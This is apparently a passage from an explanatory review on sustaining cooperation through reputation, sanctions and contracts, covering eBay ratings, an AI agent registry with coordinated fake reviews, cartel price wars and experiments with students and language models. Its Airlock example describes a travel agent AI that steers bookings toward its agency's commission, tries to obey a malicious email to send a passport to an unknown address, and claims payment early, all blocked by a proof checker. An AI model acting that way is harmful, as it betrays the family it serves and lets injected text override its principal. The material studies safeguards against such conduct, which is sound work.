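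In the cap game, a newcomer might have to hand over her cap in her first week while her established partner keeps his, so she gets 0 instead of 3. With a δ of 0.9, Rose would lose 2.7 in today's terms if she had to go through this again, enough to deter her from cheating. The established partner gets 5, so the pair together lose only 1 compared with a fair swap. If traders instead refused to swap with newcomers for two weeks, each pair would lose 4 in each of those weeks.

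Honest newcomers face this distrust too, although they have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick consider some such disadvantage inherent in any system that lets people choose whether their reputation follows them. Treating newcomers well would remove the disadvantage, but it would also make new names valuable to cheats. The treatment of newcomers also limits how severely a market can punish anyone, because a person facing three weeks of distrust under an old name will take a new one if that means only two weeks.

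An entry fee still burdens honest newcomers. To deter cheating, the fee must be more than 2, but a single swap is worth only 2 more to Rose than keeping her own cap, so someone who wants to make one honest swap and leave would never pay it. A marketplace could instead give each person one free name that they can't replace. The Chinese identity system described earlier comes close to this within a single service, because a person who returns to a service always has the same pseudonym there.

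### What a good record was worth on eBay

A reputation deters cheating only if customers favor sellers with good records. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested this in *The value of reputation on eBay*, the first randomized field experiment on an online reputation system. An established dealer sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one lot in each pair under his usual name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

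Whether an 8.1% premium is enough to keep a seller honest depends on what he could gain by cheating. Suppose he could save half the price of a lot by taking the money and sending nothing. If he lost his good reputation as a result, the lost premiums would exceed his gain after seven more sales. An active dealer would make that many quickly, but someone clearing out an attic might never do so. The calculation also assumes that rebuilding a good reputation takes at least seven sales.

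In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared fairly new sellers with and without negative feedback and found that one or two negative ratings did not hurt them. The ratings identified the seller and recorded that something had gone wrong, but they cost the seller nothing. New sellers already earned less than established ones, so buyers may have had little trust left to lose.

The experiment involved one dealer, one kind of cheap collectable and eBay's feedback system as it was about two decades ago. Programs that buy on people's behalf may give ratings more or less weight than human buyers do.

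### Getting customers to report honestly

Customers have little reason to leave ratings and may have reason to lie, since a seller can offer them a discount for praise or a rival can pay them for complaints. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, explain that the remedy depends on what the ratings are for.

Some ratings help customers find out which seller is more capable, such as ratings of an online service that runs every request through the same program. If the service fails for one customer, it is more likely to fail for others, and a marketplace can use this connection to reward honest reports. Suppose a service is equally likely to be good and work 90% of the time or poor and work 30% of the time. The marketplace pays each customer a bonus if her report matches that of another, randomly chosen customer.

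1. If the service worked for her, there is a 75% chance that it worked for the other customer too.
2. If it failed for her, the chance that it worked for the other customer is only 37.5%.
3. So if the other customer reports honestly, an honest report is the more likely to match in both cases.
4. If the service offers her 2 to hide a failure, the bonus must be at least 8, because lying reduces her chance of a match by 25 percentage points.

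Like the committee members who checked posts, the customers could match each other by all approving everything. In *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, Jurca (2007) designs payments meant to resist such collusion.

Other ratings are meant to punish a seller who doesn't try. A barber decides how much care to take with each customer, so one careless shave may not predict the next. If everyone knows that he satisfies 90% of his customers, a customer whose chin he cuts still expects the other customer to report a good shave, so the bonus would pay her to lie.

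For these cases, Jurca and Faltings propose that the seller report first. He can admit that the service was bad and refund the customer, in which case she leaves no rating. If he claims that it was good and she says it was bad, one of them must be lying. The marketplace can't tell which, so it penalizes both. He gets a negative rating and she pays a small fine.

In one example, a pizza is worth 2 to the customer if it arrives hot and nothing if it arrives late. She pays the seller 1 for a delivered pizza, while a restaurant that never disappoints charges 1.2. Sending a courier at once costs the seller 0.8 and gets the pizza there on time in 99% of cases. If he does this and refunds every late order, he earns an average of 0.19 per order.

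When a pizza is late, the seller can keep 1 by insisting that it was on time. If the customer then never comes back, he loses 0.19 on each order she would have placed. Admitting the delay is worthwhile for him if his discount factor δ between her orders is above 0.84. Sending no courier is slightly less tempting, and a δ of 0.81 is enough to deter it.

In this arrangement, the customer's threat to leave disciplines the seller. In the best equilibria, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse, she never files a negative report. She may tolerate some cheating to avoid paying for the restaurant, so the seller's record stays clean even if he sometimes cheats her. If one pizza in ten arrives cold without a refund, she still averages 0.8 per order, the same as at the restaurant. Jurca and Faltings show that up to 10% of the reports could therefore be false. If the restaurant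 charged 1.1, the limit would fall to 5%.

Customers can reduce this hidden cheating by complaining every time, despite the fine, until the seller learns to expect it. This reputation for complaining is easier to build when the fine is small.

### Why a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

So far, Rose's temptation has stayed at 2 no matter how much people trust her. In many markets, customers trust a better-known agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* examines how this affects the agent's incentives. In its model, a reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence is behind them). Both bring in business, and each is worth more when the other is high. An agent with a perfect score from two customers may attract less business than one with a slightly lower score from two thousand.

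In each period, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or take some of what they have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation. More business increases both the amount it can take and the fees it would lose by taking it. Which of the two grows faster depends on the fee, the share it can take and how much it values the future.

The table uses figures from the paper's numerical examples. The agent earns a fee of 6% and can take 70% of the business it handles. In the last two rows it also posts a deposit of 20% of that business, which costs it 3% of the deposit each period. The table leaves out what the agent spends on good service and what it could earn under a new name.

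| δ | Deposit | Business handled | Gain from cheating now | Value of all fees from staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.9 | None | 1,000 | 700 | 600 |
| 0.95 | None | 100 | 70 | 120 |
| 0.95 | None | 1,000 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 1,000 | 500 | 540 |

With a δ of 0.9 and no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows in proportion to the agent's business. If starting again costs a fixed 50, the agent stays honest while it handles less than 500 and cheats once it handles more. Its customers would see a long, flawless record followed by a theft. With a δ of 0.95, more business gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

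When δ is 0.9, the deposit makes honesty more profitable than cheating, but it costs an honest agent 0.6 per period on 100 of business, a tenth of the fee. It also gives the agent less reason to attract customers by improving its service, because each extra customer requires a larger deposit and so brings in less profit. The paper therefore recommends a deposit just large enough to prevent cheating.

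A deposit can increase the temptation to cheat. Suppose δ is 0.95 and money tied up in a deposit could earn 7.5% per period elsewhere. For each extra unit of deposit, a cheat forfeits 1, but an agent that stays honest forever loses 1.5 in forgone returns, measured in present value. This case may be uncommon, since an agent with access to such returns would normally discount the future more heavily. The paper also shows that, within the model's limits, which keep the cost of deposits below the fee, a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change very slowly.

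*Tempting the Agent* suggests lowering this cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses. Interest seems safer, because an agent may not much mind losing an asset it has little other use for.

The model also shows why an average rating is a weak punishment, since an agent that keeps its name after cheating keeps much of its reputation. An agent with 1,000 five-star ratings that receives a one-star rating still averages 4.996. In the simulations, agents generally cheated in fewer situations when cheating forced them to start again under a new name. A marketplace could get this effect by clearly marking an agent's name after a proven theft, instead of adding a rating to its average.

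These are results about a model in which the agent's ratings respond predictably to its service and nobody manipulates them.

### An open registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and anyone can use it without permission. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

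| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
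| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry is weak on all three conditions. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so the owner can sell a good record to someone who didn't earn it. The only check on reviewers is that an agent's owner or authorized operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening another account.

Ratings have no common scale. On Ethereum, reviewers used the label "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. On Base, hundreds of ratings recorded revenue, averaging about 1,640. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average, so one extreme number can distort it. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping scores at 100 would prevent this but not ordinary inflation. In a sample of ratings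 that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, one more perfect score would lift the median agent's average above 90.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when their accounts received their first funds from the same account. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the reviewers, because a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

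The flagged ratings did not always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had only flagged ratings, so no comparison was possible for them.

Not much money depended on these scores. On Base, the median agent for which Xiong and colleagues could identify payments had received 70 cents, which they note is still 259 times the cost of a rating. But payments received don't measure the gain from a better score, and the study doesn't establish that anyone lost money because of a false one. It does show that the ratings would offer little protection if larger sums came to depend on them.

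The standard's designers didn't intend the plain average to serve as a measure of trust. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the system for judging reviewers didn't exist yet, so they recommend building more protection into the registry:

- a standard test of whether an agent is active
- a fixed unit and range for each label
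- a median or similar summary, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- evidence of a real payment or task behind each rating
- a cost of influencing a score that rises with what depends on it
- a default filter for groups of accounts with the same source of money

Some of these measures would achieve little alone. A median resists manipulation only while most ratings are honest, and on Base 92.6% of the ratings came from flagged reviewers. Requiring a payment wouldn't stop owners from paying their own agents through another account, since they would get the money back. A marketplace commission would help. At 5%, for example, faking 100 dollars of business would cost 5 dollars. The filter would also need updating, because owners could start funding their accounts from different sources.

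### What reputation can judge that a contract can't

A fixed sanction requires a rule that somebody can apply. Bill can stop buying from Rose because her peaches were hard, even if he can't prove it to a court, and if other customers trust his ratings, she can lose their business too. Ratings can also cover things the parties never thought to put in a contract, such as whether she answered his questions patiently.

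Punishment is also cheaper, because a customer who leaves a bad seller for a better one is acting in his own interest and doesn't have to be paid. The punishment works even if the seller has no assets, because she loses future income.

Customers still have to recognise bad work. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of an AI agent that hires another to summarise part of a contract. The summary is well written but mixes up which party must compensate the other. If the hiring agent doesn't notice the error, it will leave a good rating. Mittal suggests testing unfamiliar agents first on a task with a known answer, and discounting an agent's old ratings whenever its underlying model changes.

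Where customers can judge the work, reputation can encourage people to do more than they promised. Jurca describes an early eleventh-century letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, to his partner Yeshua ben Ismail in Alexandria. Khalluf had sold Yeshua's pepper for 133 when demand was poor. Shortly before the ships sailed, new buyers arrived and he sold his own pepper for 140 to 142. He could have kept the difference, since 133 had been a reasonable price at the time, but he shared the better price with Yeshua.

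In the same letter Khalluf ended the partnership, so he wasn't trying to keep Yeshua's business. He may simply have been generous. But both men were Maghribis, members of a community of Jewish traders who regularly told one another how their partners had behaved. Khalluf wrote that he had sold Yeshua's pepper when he did because he feared arousing suspicion.

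## Can agents cooperate when one of the conditions is missing?

Reputation works only if agents know whom to avoid. Agents sometimes cooperate without this information, either because one breach hurts everybody or because nobody can commit one. These cases test whether cooperation requires all three conditions.

### Punishing the whole group

Firms in a price-fixing cartel promise one another to restrict output to keep the price high. Each could earn more by secretly selling more than its share. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) assume that the firms can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. Even if they suspected one firm, they would have no way to punish only that firm.

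Firms that agree to restrict output can also agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, then go back to restricting output after a fixed time. A firm that overproduces risks starting a price war that hurts it along with the others.

Suppose the agreement earns a firm an extra profit of c per week. The price falls below the trigger in a fraction f of normal weeks even if nobody cheats, and the firms resume cooperation T weeks later. In today's terms, a price war costs the firm

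**c × (δ − δᵀ) ÷ (1 − δ + f × (δ − δᵀ))**

Cheating doesn't pay if the cost of a price war, multiplied by the extra chance of causing one, is at least as large as the gain. In an example from Green and Porter, f is 2.5% and T is 11, so an average of forty weeks of high prices precede each ten-week price war. With a weekly δ of 0.99, a price war costs a firm about 7.7 weeks of extra profit. With a δ of 0.5, it costs less than one week of extra profit, which is too little to deter much cheating.

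In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. When a price war begins, every firm can work out that weak demand caused it. The firms go through with it anyway, because if low prices didn't trigger price wars, each firm could overproduce without being punished. Price wars therefore hold the cartel together, although economists had often taken them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. Green and Porter believed that American railways behaved this way in the 1880s.

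If the warehouse firms had no investigator, they could do something similar by closing the warehouse for a while after every alarm. A theft raises the chance of an alarm from 0.05 to 0.9, so a firm that would gain 10 by stealing won't do so if each firm loses at least 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8, from every closure. For the case where nobody has stolen anything, the table compares closing the warehouse with fining one firm.

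| Response to an alarm | Smallest loss that deters, with 20 firms | Cost of false alarms to all 20 firms, per period | The same cost with 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm loses | 11.8 each | 11.8 | 59 |
| The firm that the investigator names pays | 11.7 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One firm, chosen at random, pays | 235 | 11.8 | 59 |

Without attribution, false alarms cost twenty times as much. Punishing everyone costs honest firms as much on average as fining one at random, but no firm needs assets of 235. The arrangement is worth keeping if sharing the warehouse saves each firm more than 0.59 per period.

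The comparison depends on having one alarm for the whole warehouse. If each firm had its own alarm with a 5% error rate, there would be one false alarm per period on average, and targeted fines would also cost honest firms 11.8 in total. However, the firms could divide the money from the fines among themselves, while closing the warehouse wastes whatever they would have earned from it.

The table also holds only if stocktaking works equally well in a larger group. One theft may be harder to notice among the stock of a hundred firms. If the chance that a theft raises the alarm fell to 0.1, each firm would have to lose 200 after every alarm.

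### Letting distrust spread from person to person

Everyone in the cartel can at least see the price, but *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) describes a community that cooperates even though each member knows only what has happened to him.

Suppose Rose, Bill and many others meet in random pairs every week to swap caps, and nobody recognises anyone. Each person hands over their cap every week until a partner cheats them, and from then on always keeps their own. If Rose cheats Bill, he cheats everyone he meets afterwards, and they do the same to their later partners, until nobody cooperates. Rose refrains from cheating because her own partners would eventually cheat her.

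In *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, Camera and Gioffré (2014) summarise a cheat's prospects in a single number, the contact rate. In the cap game, this is the share of her present and future meetings in which her partner still cooperates, with later meetings counting for less. She gets 5 in those meetings and 1 in the others, compared with 3 every week if she stays honest. She therefore gains nothing by cheating if she is patient enough that the contact rate is at most one half.

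With four people, the calculation is short:

1. In the first week Rose cheats Bill, so there are now two cheats.
2. Each week after that, there is a one in three chance that she and Bill meet each other and nothing changes.
3. Otherwise they meet the other two people, and from the next week everyone cheats.
4. The contact rate comes to (1 − δ)(3 + δ) ÷ (3 − δ), which is at most one half if δ is at least 0.69.

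The same method gives the middle row of the next table for twenty people.

| What happens after Rose cheats Bill | Smallest δ that deters her, 4 people | Smallest δ that deters her, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns that it was Rose and distrusts her | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distrust spreads without names | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Only Bill recognises and distrusts her | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Contagion deters cheating less well than a public record but better than private grudges. It also works in fairly large populations because the number of agents who cheat can double every week, so squaring the population only about doubles the time distrust takes to reach everyone.

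The threat works only if Bill is willing to pass the distrust on by cheating his next partner. He might prefer to accept his loss and keep cooperating, so that the community lasts longer. He will cheat only if the gain outweighs the harm to his own future.

Mistakes are a greater problem. If each of twenty people accidentally keeps their cap once in a thousand weeks, the collapse will begin after about a year on average. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point to accounts of Somalia in which small offences set off major feuds. However, *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that a community relying on contagion can tolerate rare mistakes and still do nearly as well as with full cooperation, for example by using a public random signal to decide when everyone should start cooperating again.

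Larger amounts of noise are more damaging. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a population in which each player sees whether a partner's past projects succeeded, but not who caused the failures. A project can succeed only if both partners cooperate, and then it succeeds with probability p. After a failure, a player stops cooperating only some of the time. Let r be the gain from cheating a cooperative partner, divided by the benefit of mutual cooperation. Even with very patient players, the share who cooperate can't exceed

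**(1 + r)/2 + √( ((1 + r)/2)² − r/p )**

If the expression under the root is negative, nobody cooperates. The average payoff is the square of this share, because both partners have to cooperate. If one honest project in ten fails, the community can achieve about 98% of the full benefit when r is 0.1, 69% when r is 0.5 and none when r is 0.6. In the cap game r is 1, so any noise rules out cooperation in this model.

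Noise does less harm to fixed partnerships than to communities, because an accident between two permanent partners affects only them, while in a community it also leads innocent people to cheat. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to interactions with little at stake, such as giving advice.

### What a few permanent cheats do to contagion

A person who makes a mistake goes back to cooperating, but some people may cheat every time, whatever the consequences. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) quotes Ellison's warning that one such "crazy" player would defeat contagion. Cooperation would collapse anyway, so Rose would lose little by cheating too. If each person has a 1% chance of being like this, a group of twenty has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes one.

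*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) adds a few such committed players to a very large population, some of whom may follow other fixed habits, such as cheating at random. Before each game, each player sees a small sample of their partner's past behaviour. Contagion no longer sustains cooperation in this setting, and whether anything else can depends on the payoffs and on what the sample contains.

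In the cap game, Rose gains 2 by keeping her cap if Bill hands his over, but only 1 if he keeps his. She therefore gains most by cheating partners with the best records, because they are the most likely to cooperate. If players see only their partners' past actions, they will therefore treat partners with bad records better than those with good ones. Always cheating becomes the best strategy, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to do so.

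Cooperation is easier to sustain if cheating gains Rose less against a cooperator than against a cheat. Players can then cooperate with anyone whose sample contains no cheating, refuse some of the time if it contains one case, and always refuse if it contains two or more. The permanent cheats now help to sustain this rule, because a partner with several cases of cheating may well be one of them, which makes refusing him sensible.

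Heller and Mohlin compare several kinds of sample. The table applies their results to the cap game, where both caps are worth 5, and shows how the answer changes with other values. It assumes very patient players who see at least two past swaps.

| What Bill sees about Rose's past swaps | Full cooperation is possible if both caps together are worth |
|---|---|
| What Rose did | Less than 4 |
| Whether the swap went well, but not who was to blame if it didn't | Less than 4.5 |
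| What both people did | Less than 4.5 |
| What Rose did, but only when her partner handed over his cap | Any amount below 6 |

In the second row, agents do cooperate without attribution. They do so over a wider range than in the first row, where refusing to trade with a cheat counts against an agent. In the second row, if Bill expects Rose to cheat him, the swap will go badly whatever he does, so keeping his cap doesn't make his record any worse.

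With the original value of 5, only the last row allows cooperation. That row counts what Rose did to partners who cooperated but not what she did to those who cheated her, so it records her own breaches fairly precisely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky reach a similar conclusion for large populations in which players recognise one another. Each player has a small chance of being a permanent cheat, so punishment has to target individuals. Personal memory is enough if the same two people meet often, but it fails when the population is much larger than 1 ÷ (1 − δ). With a δ of 0.99 that number is 100, so in a town of 10,000 people Bill can't count on meeting Rose again soon enough for his memory to matter.

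Other people would have to punish Rose for him, but it would take them too long to find out about her just by being cheated. Each meeting tells a player only whether one partner cooperated, and there are thousands of individuals to keep track of. If partners share lists of known cheats before each game, the names can reach almost everyone in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the population. The simplest version of this scheme can fail if a large share of the population turns out to be permanent cheats, but Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a more complicated version that doesn't.

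A group can cooperate without attribution, but doing so is much harder in a large population that contains a few agents nobody can deter. Open markets for software agents are likely to be like this, because faulty or hijacked programs may ignore penalties.

### Programs that read each other before acting

Agents can sometimes cooperate without sanctions for breaches. In a program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

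Suppose Rose submits a program that hands over her cap if Bill's program has exactly the same text, and otherwise keeps it. If Bill submits the same program, they swap and get 3 each. If he submits any other program, Rose's program keeps her cap, and he gets 1 at most. He therefore does best by submitting the same program, even if they will never meet again.

Comparing texts is a crude test, because one extra space in Bill's program would stop the trade even though the two programs would have behaved identically. A cleverer program could try to predict what the other will do, but if the other is an agent built on a large language model, reading the model's billions of numerical settings may reveal very little about how the agent will act. Not trading is also an equilibrium. If Bill submits a program that always keeps its cap, Rose can do no better than to submit one too.

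Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, objects that earlier versions of this idea either require agents to read each other's code or are only theoretical. Ondras instead proposes a wrapper, software that all the agents must go through. Each agent declares whether it will cooperate, and the wrapper makes the declaration binding. Declaring cooperation is then never worse than declaring defection and is sometimes better. Ondras proved this in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

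The proof covers games called stag hunts, in which an agent prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Agents may still fail to cooperate because each fears that the others won't. Bill and Rose have a harder problem, because each wants to keep both caps even when sure that the other will cooperate. The proof also assumes a truthful source of information, called an oracle.

### Blocking the breach

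A proof-carrying contract lets an agent act only when it can prove that its request respects the agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues call the program that checks these proofs the Airlock. The agent works inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through it.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro payment for the agency.

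1. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock refuses.
2. The agent asks for a rating. An AI model that both sides chose in advance gives the hotel 5. The agent asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
3. An email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to obey, and the Airlock refuses.
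4. The agent claims its payment while the visa application is still pending. The Airlock refuses again.
5. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that it has finished. The Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

The Airlock never detects that the agent was serving the agency's interests in step 1 or following a malicious email in step 3, so it doesn't need attribution. It also imposes no fines.

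For each request, the agent has to prove that every clause will hold in every situation that could arise during the operation, including ones it can't see. For example, if it has already committed 900 euros, it can't prove that a booking of up to 1,200 stays within the budget. The proof must also allow for changes while the Airlock is checking it. The Airlock relies on a description of what each operation can do, so if the description leaves out a fee, the agent may prove that an unaffordable booking is safe.

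Blocking forbidden actions doesn't make the agent do any work. If it books nothing for 30 days, it breaks none of the three limits, and the family gets its 300 euros back but has no trip. The agency's reason to finish the job is that it won't be paid otherwise, so this part of the contract still depends on an incentive.

All three approaches replace evidence about a past breach with assumptions about what will happen.

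| Approach | Identity | Specification | Enforcing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | The program that each side reads is the one that will run | The text is enough to show whether the program will cooperate | The computer runs both programs unchanged |
| Proof-carrying contract | The Airlock in use is the one that the parties inspected | The clauses express what the parties want, and the descriptions cover everything an operation can do | The proof checker works, and the agent can't act outside the Airlock |
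| Commitment wrapper | Each declaration comes from the agent it names, which the design only sketches how to check | The agents' payoffs are those of a stag hunt | The oracle is truthful, and no agent can avoid the wrapper |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than the character of an unknown agent. Many agents can use the same Airlock, so one careful inspection can protect many agreements. But the parties also have to define a breach in advance, in enough detail for a machine to apply the definition. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Their current version also covers only one agent under one contract.

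### When agents want to keep their word

Rose will keep her promise without a penalty or Airlock if she cares enough about Bill, but he may not know that she does. Suppose Bill must hand over his cap first. He gets 3 if Rose keeps her promise, 0 if she breaks it, and 1 if he refuses to trade. If he considers only his own payoff, he will trust a stranger only if at least one in three strangers would keep the promise.

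Training AI agents to comply could raise that share, but a dishonest owner would then profit more from sending an agent that only appears trustworthy. Bill could still need a deposit from strangers, even if most of them would not cheat him without one.

### Which claim survives

Cooperation does not always require violations to be attributable, measurable and costly. It occurs in the cartel, which punishes everyone, among the cap swappers, who don't know one another's names, and with the Airlock, which imposes no penalty.

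All three conditions are still necessary when agents would gain from a breach and comply only because they fear a penalty aimed at the violator, although the evidence doesn't have to be perfect.

Measurement is the hardest of the three conditions to do without. Members of a cartel have to see the price, and Bill has to notice that Rose kept her cap. The Airlock needs an exact definition of a breach before the agent acts. Only agents that want to keep their word can cooperate without measurement, and even they need to understand what they promised.

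Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee that anyone will cooperate. In Heller and Mohlin's model, everybody cheating is always an equilibrium, however much players can see of one another's past, because a good record brings no benefit if nobody rewards it. Agents can also refuse to make an enforceable promise, for instance because they fear being wrongly accused.

A promise can meet all three conditions and still be a bad one. Green and Porter note that bidders for public contracts could take turns to submit the lowest bid. If a rival bid low out of turn, the others would see at once that it had happened and which rival had done it. That rival would lose its share of a profitable arrangement. Makers of high-voltage switchgear allocated turns by the phases of the moon. Such a scheme satisfies all three conditions better than most honest contracts do, but it makes buyers pay more.

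## What have experiments with people and AI agents found?

The models described so far predict when a sanction should work. Experiments can test these predictions by removing a penalty and observing what people or programs do. But researchers often change two conditions at once, or vary the penalty while software supplies perfect evidence of violations. The conclusions an experiment supports therefore depend on which conditions the researchers held fixed.

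### Students who could punish one another

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. In every period, each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to its contributor. Each student therefore earned most by contributing nothing.

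The students played ten periods like this and ten with a second stage, in which they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that period. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten points to the same person cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group, while others joined a new random group every period.

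The second stage, in which students could pay to punish, raised contributions a great deal. If the students had cared only about money, it would have made no difference, because none of them would have paid.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All periods, no punishment | All periods, punishment | Final period, no punishment | Final period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
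| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In the fixed groups, each token below the others' average drew roughly 0.42 extra punishment points. If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes only 10 tokens, he earns 38 before punishment instead of 32, a gain of 6. But his shortfall draws about 4.2 extra points, which cost him 16. In the changing groups, the same shortfall would cost him only about 9, which is still more than he gains. Contributions were lower in those groups.

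The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because without the second stage the students saw only their group's total contribution. Fehr and Gächter therefore changed attribution and cost together, and some students may have contributed more because the others could see what they gave. Some evidence suggests that the punishment itself mattered. In the fixed groups, 89% of the sanctions on students who had held something back were followed by a higher contribution in the next period, and the average increase over all the sanctions was 4.6 tokens. But some of these students might have given more anyway after seeing what the others gave.

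Attribution didn't require a lasting identity. The software shuffled the order in which it displayed the other members' contributions, so nobody could recognise a free-rider from an earlier period. Attribution within a single period was enough because the punishment, unlike a loss of reputation, followed at once.

Punishment also reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the target. The fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three periods, but about 20% more by the final period. The changing groups earned more with punishment only in the last two periods, and the gain was about 10% at the end. Students also punished some people who had contributed more than average. In a questionnaire, they gave several reasons for this, including revenge by free-riders who expected the cooperators to punish them.

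The students always saw the true contributions. If the screen had shown one full contribution in ten as zero, a student in a fixed group who always contributed everything would have lost about 27 of his 32 tokens each time this happened to him, or 2.7 per period on average. This assumes that group members punished what they saw at the same rate as before. People who knew that the screen was unreliable might punish less, which would spare honest members but also weaken the deterrent.

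### Language models in social dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player version of the students' game, a game about trusting another player with an investment, and a game in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price.

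The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** after each round, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner.
- **Reputation:** partners changed every round, but each model saw its new partner's last three rounds. In one version it also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** a model could let a program choose for it, following a published plan that depended on which other players had done the same.
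- **Contracts:** the models proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did.

A score of 0 in the next table means that everyone defects, and 1 means that everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after successful models become more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
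| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

A contract can change the payoffs in the same way as the penalty that enforces a promised cap. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating. If both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. The software records who defected and transfers the points itself, so violations are always attributable, measurable and costly.

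In the reputation games, the software also kept exact records under fixed identities, but the other models had to make defection costly by refusing to cooperate with defectors and rewarding cooperators. They were bad at rewarding cooperators. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a model gained little from a good record. In theory, rational players with detailed enough records can sustain full cooperation this way, so the low scores reflect how the models used the information. Adding details about partners' partners didn't help them, although the difference between the two reputation scores is small enough to be chance.

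The last column comes from a calculation in which models that score well become more common and weaker ones die out, but no model learns anything. The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition means the best-scoring models were those that cooperated with one another.

Contracts divided the gains unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without extended reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude averaged 0.56. Gemini's average was more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

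### Stating a rule and enforcing it

Experiments can also measure how often models break promises that nothing enforces. In the chip game from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, two copies of the same model cross a board by giving up chips that match the colours of its squares. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each leftover chip, so it can gain 5 points by breaking a promise to give up a chip for its partner's move.

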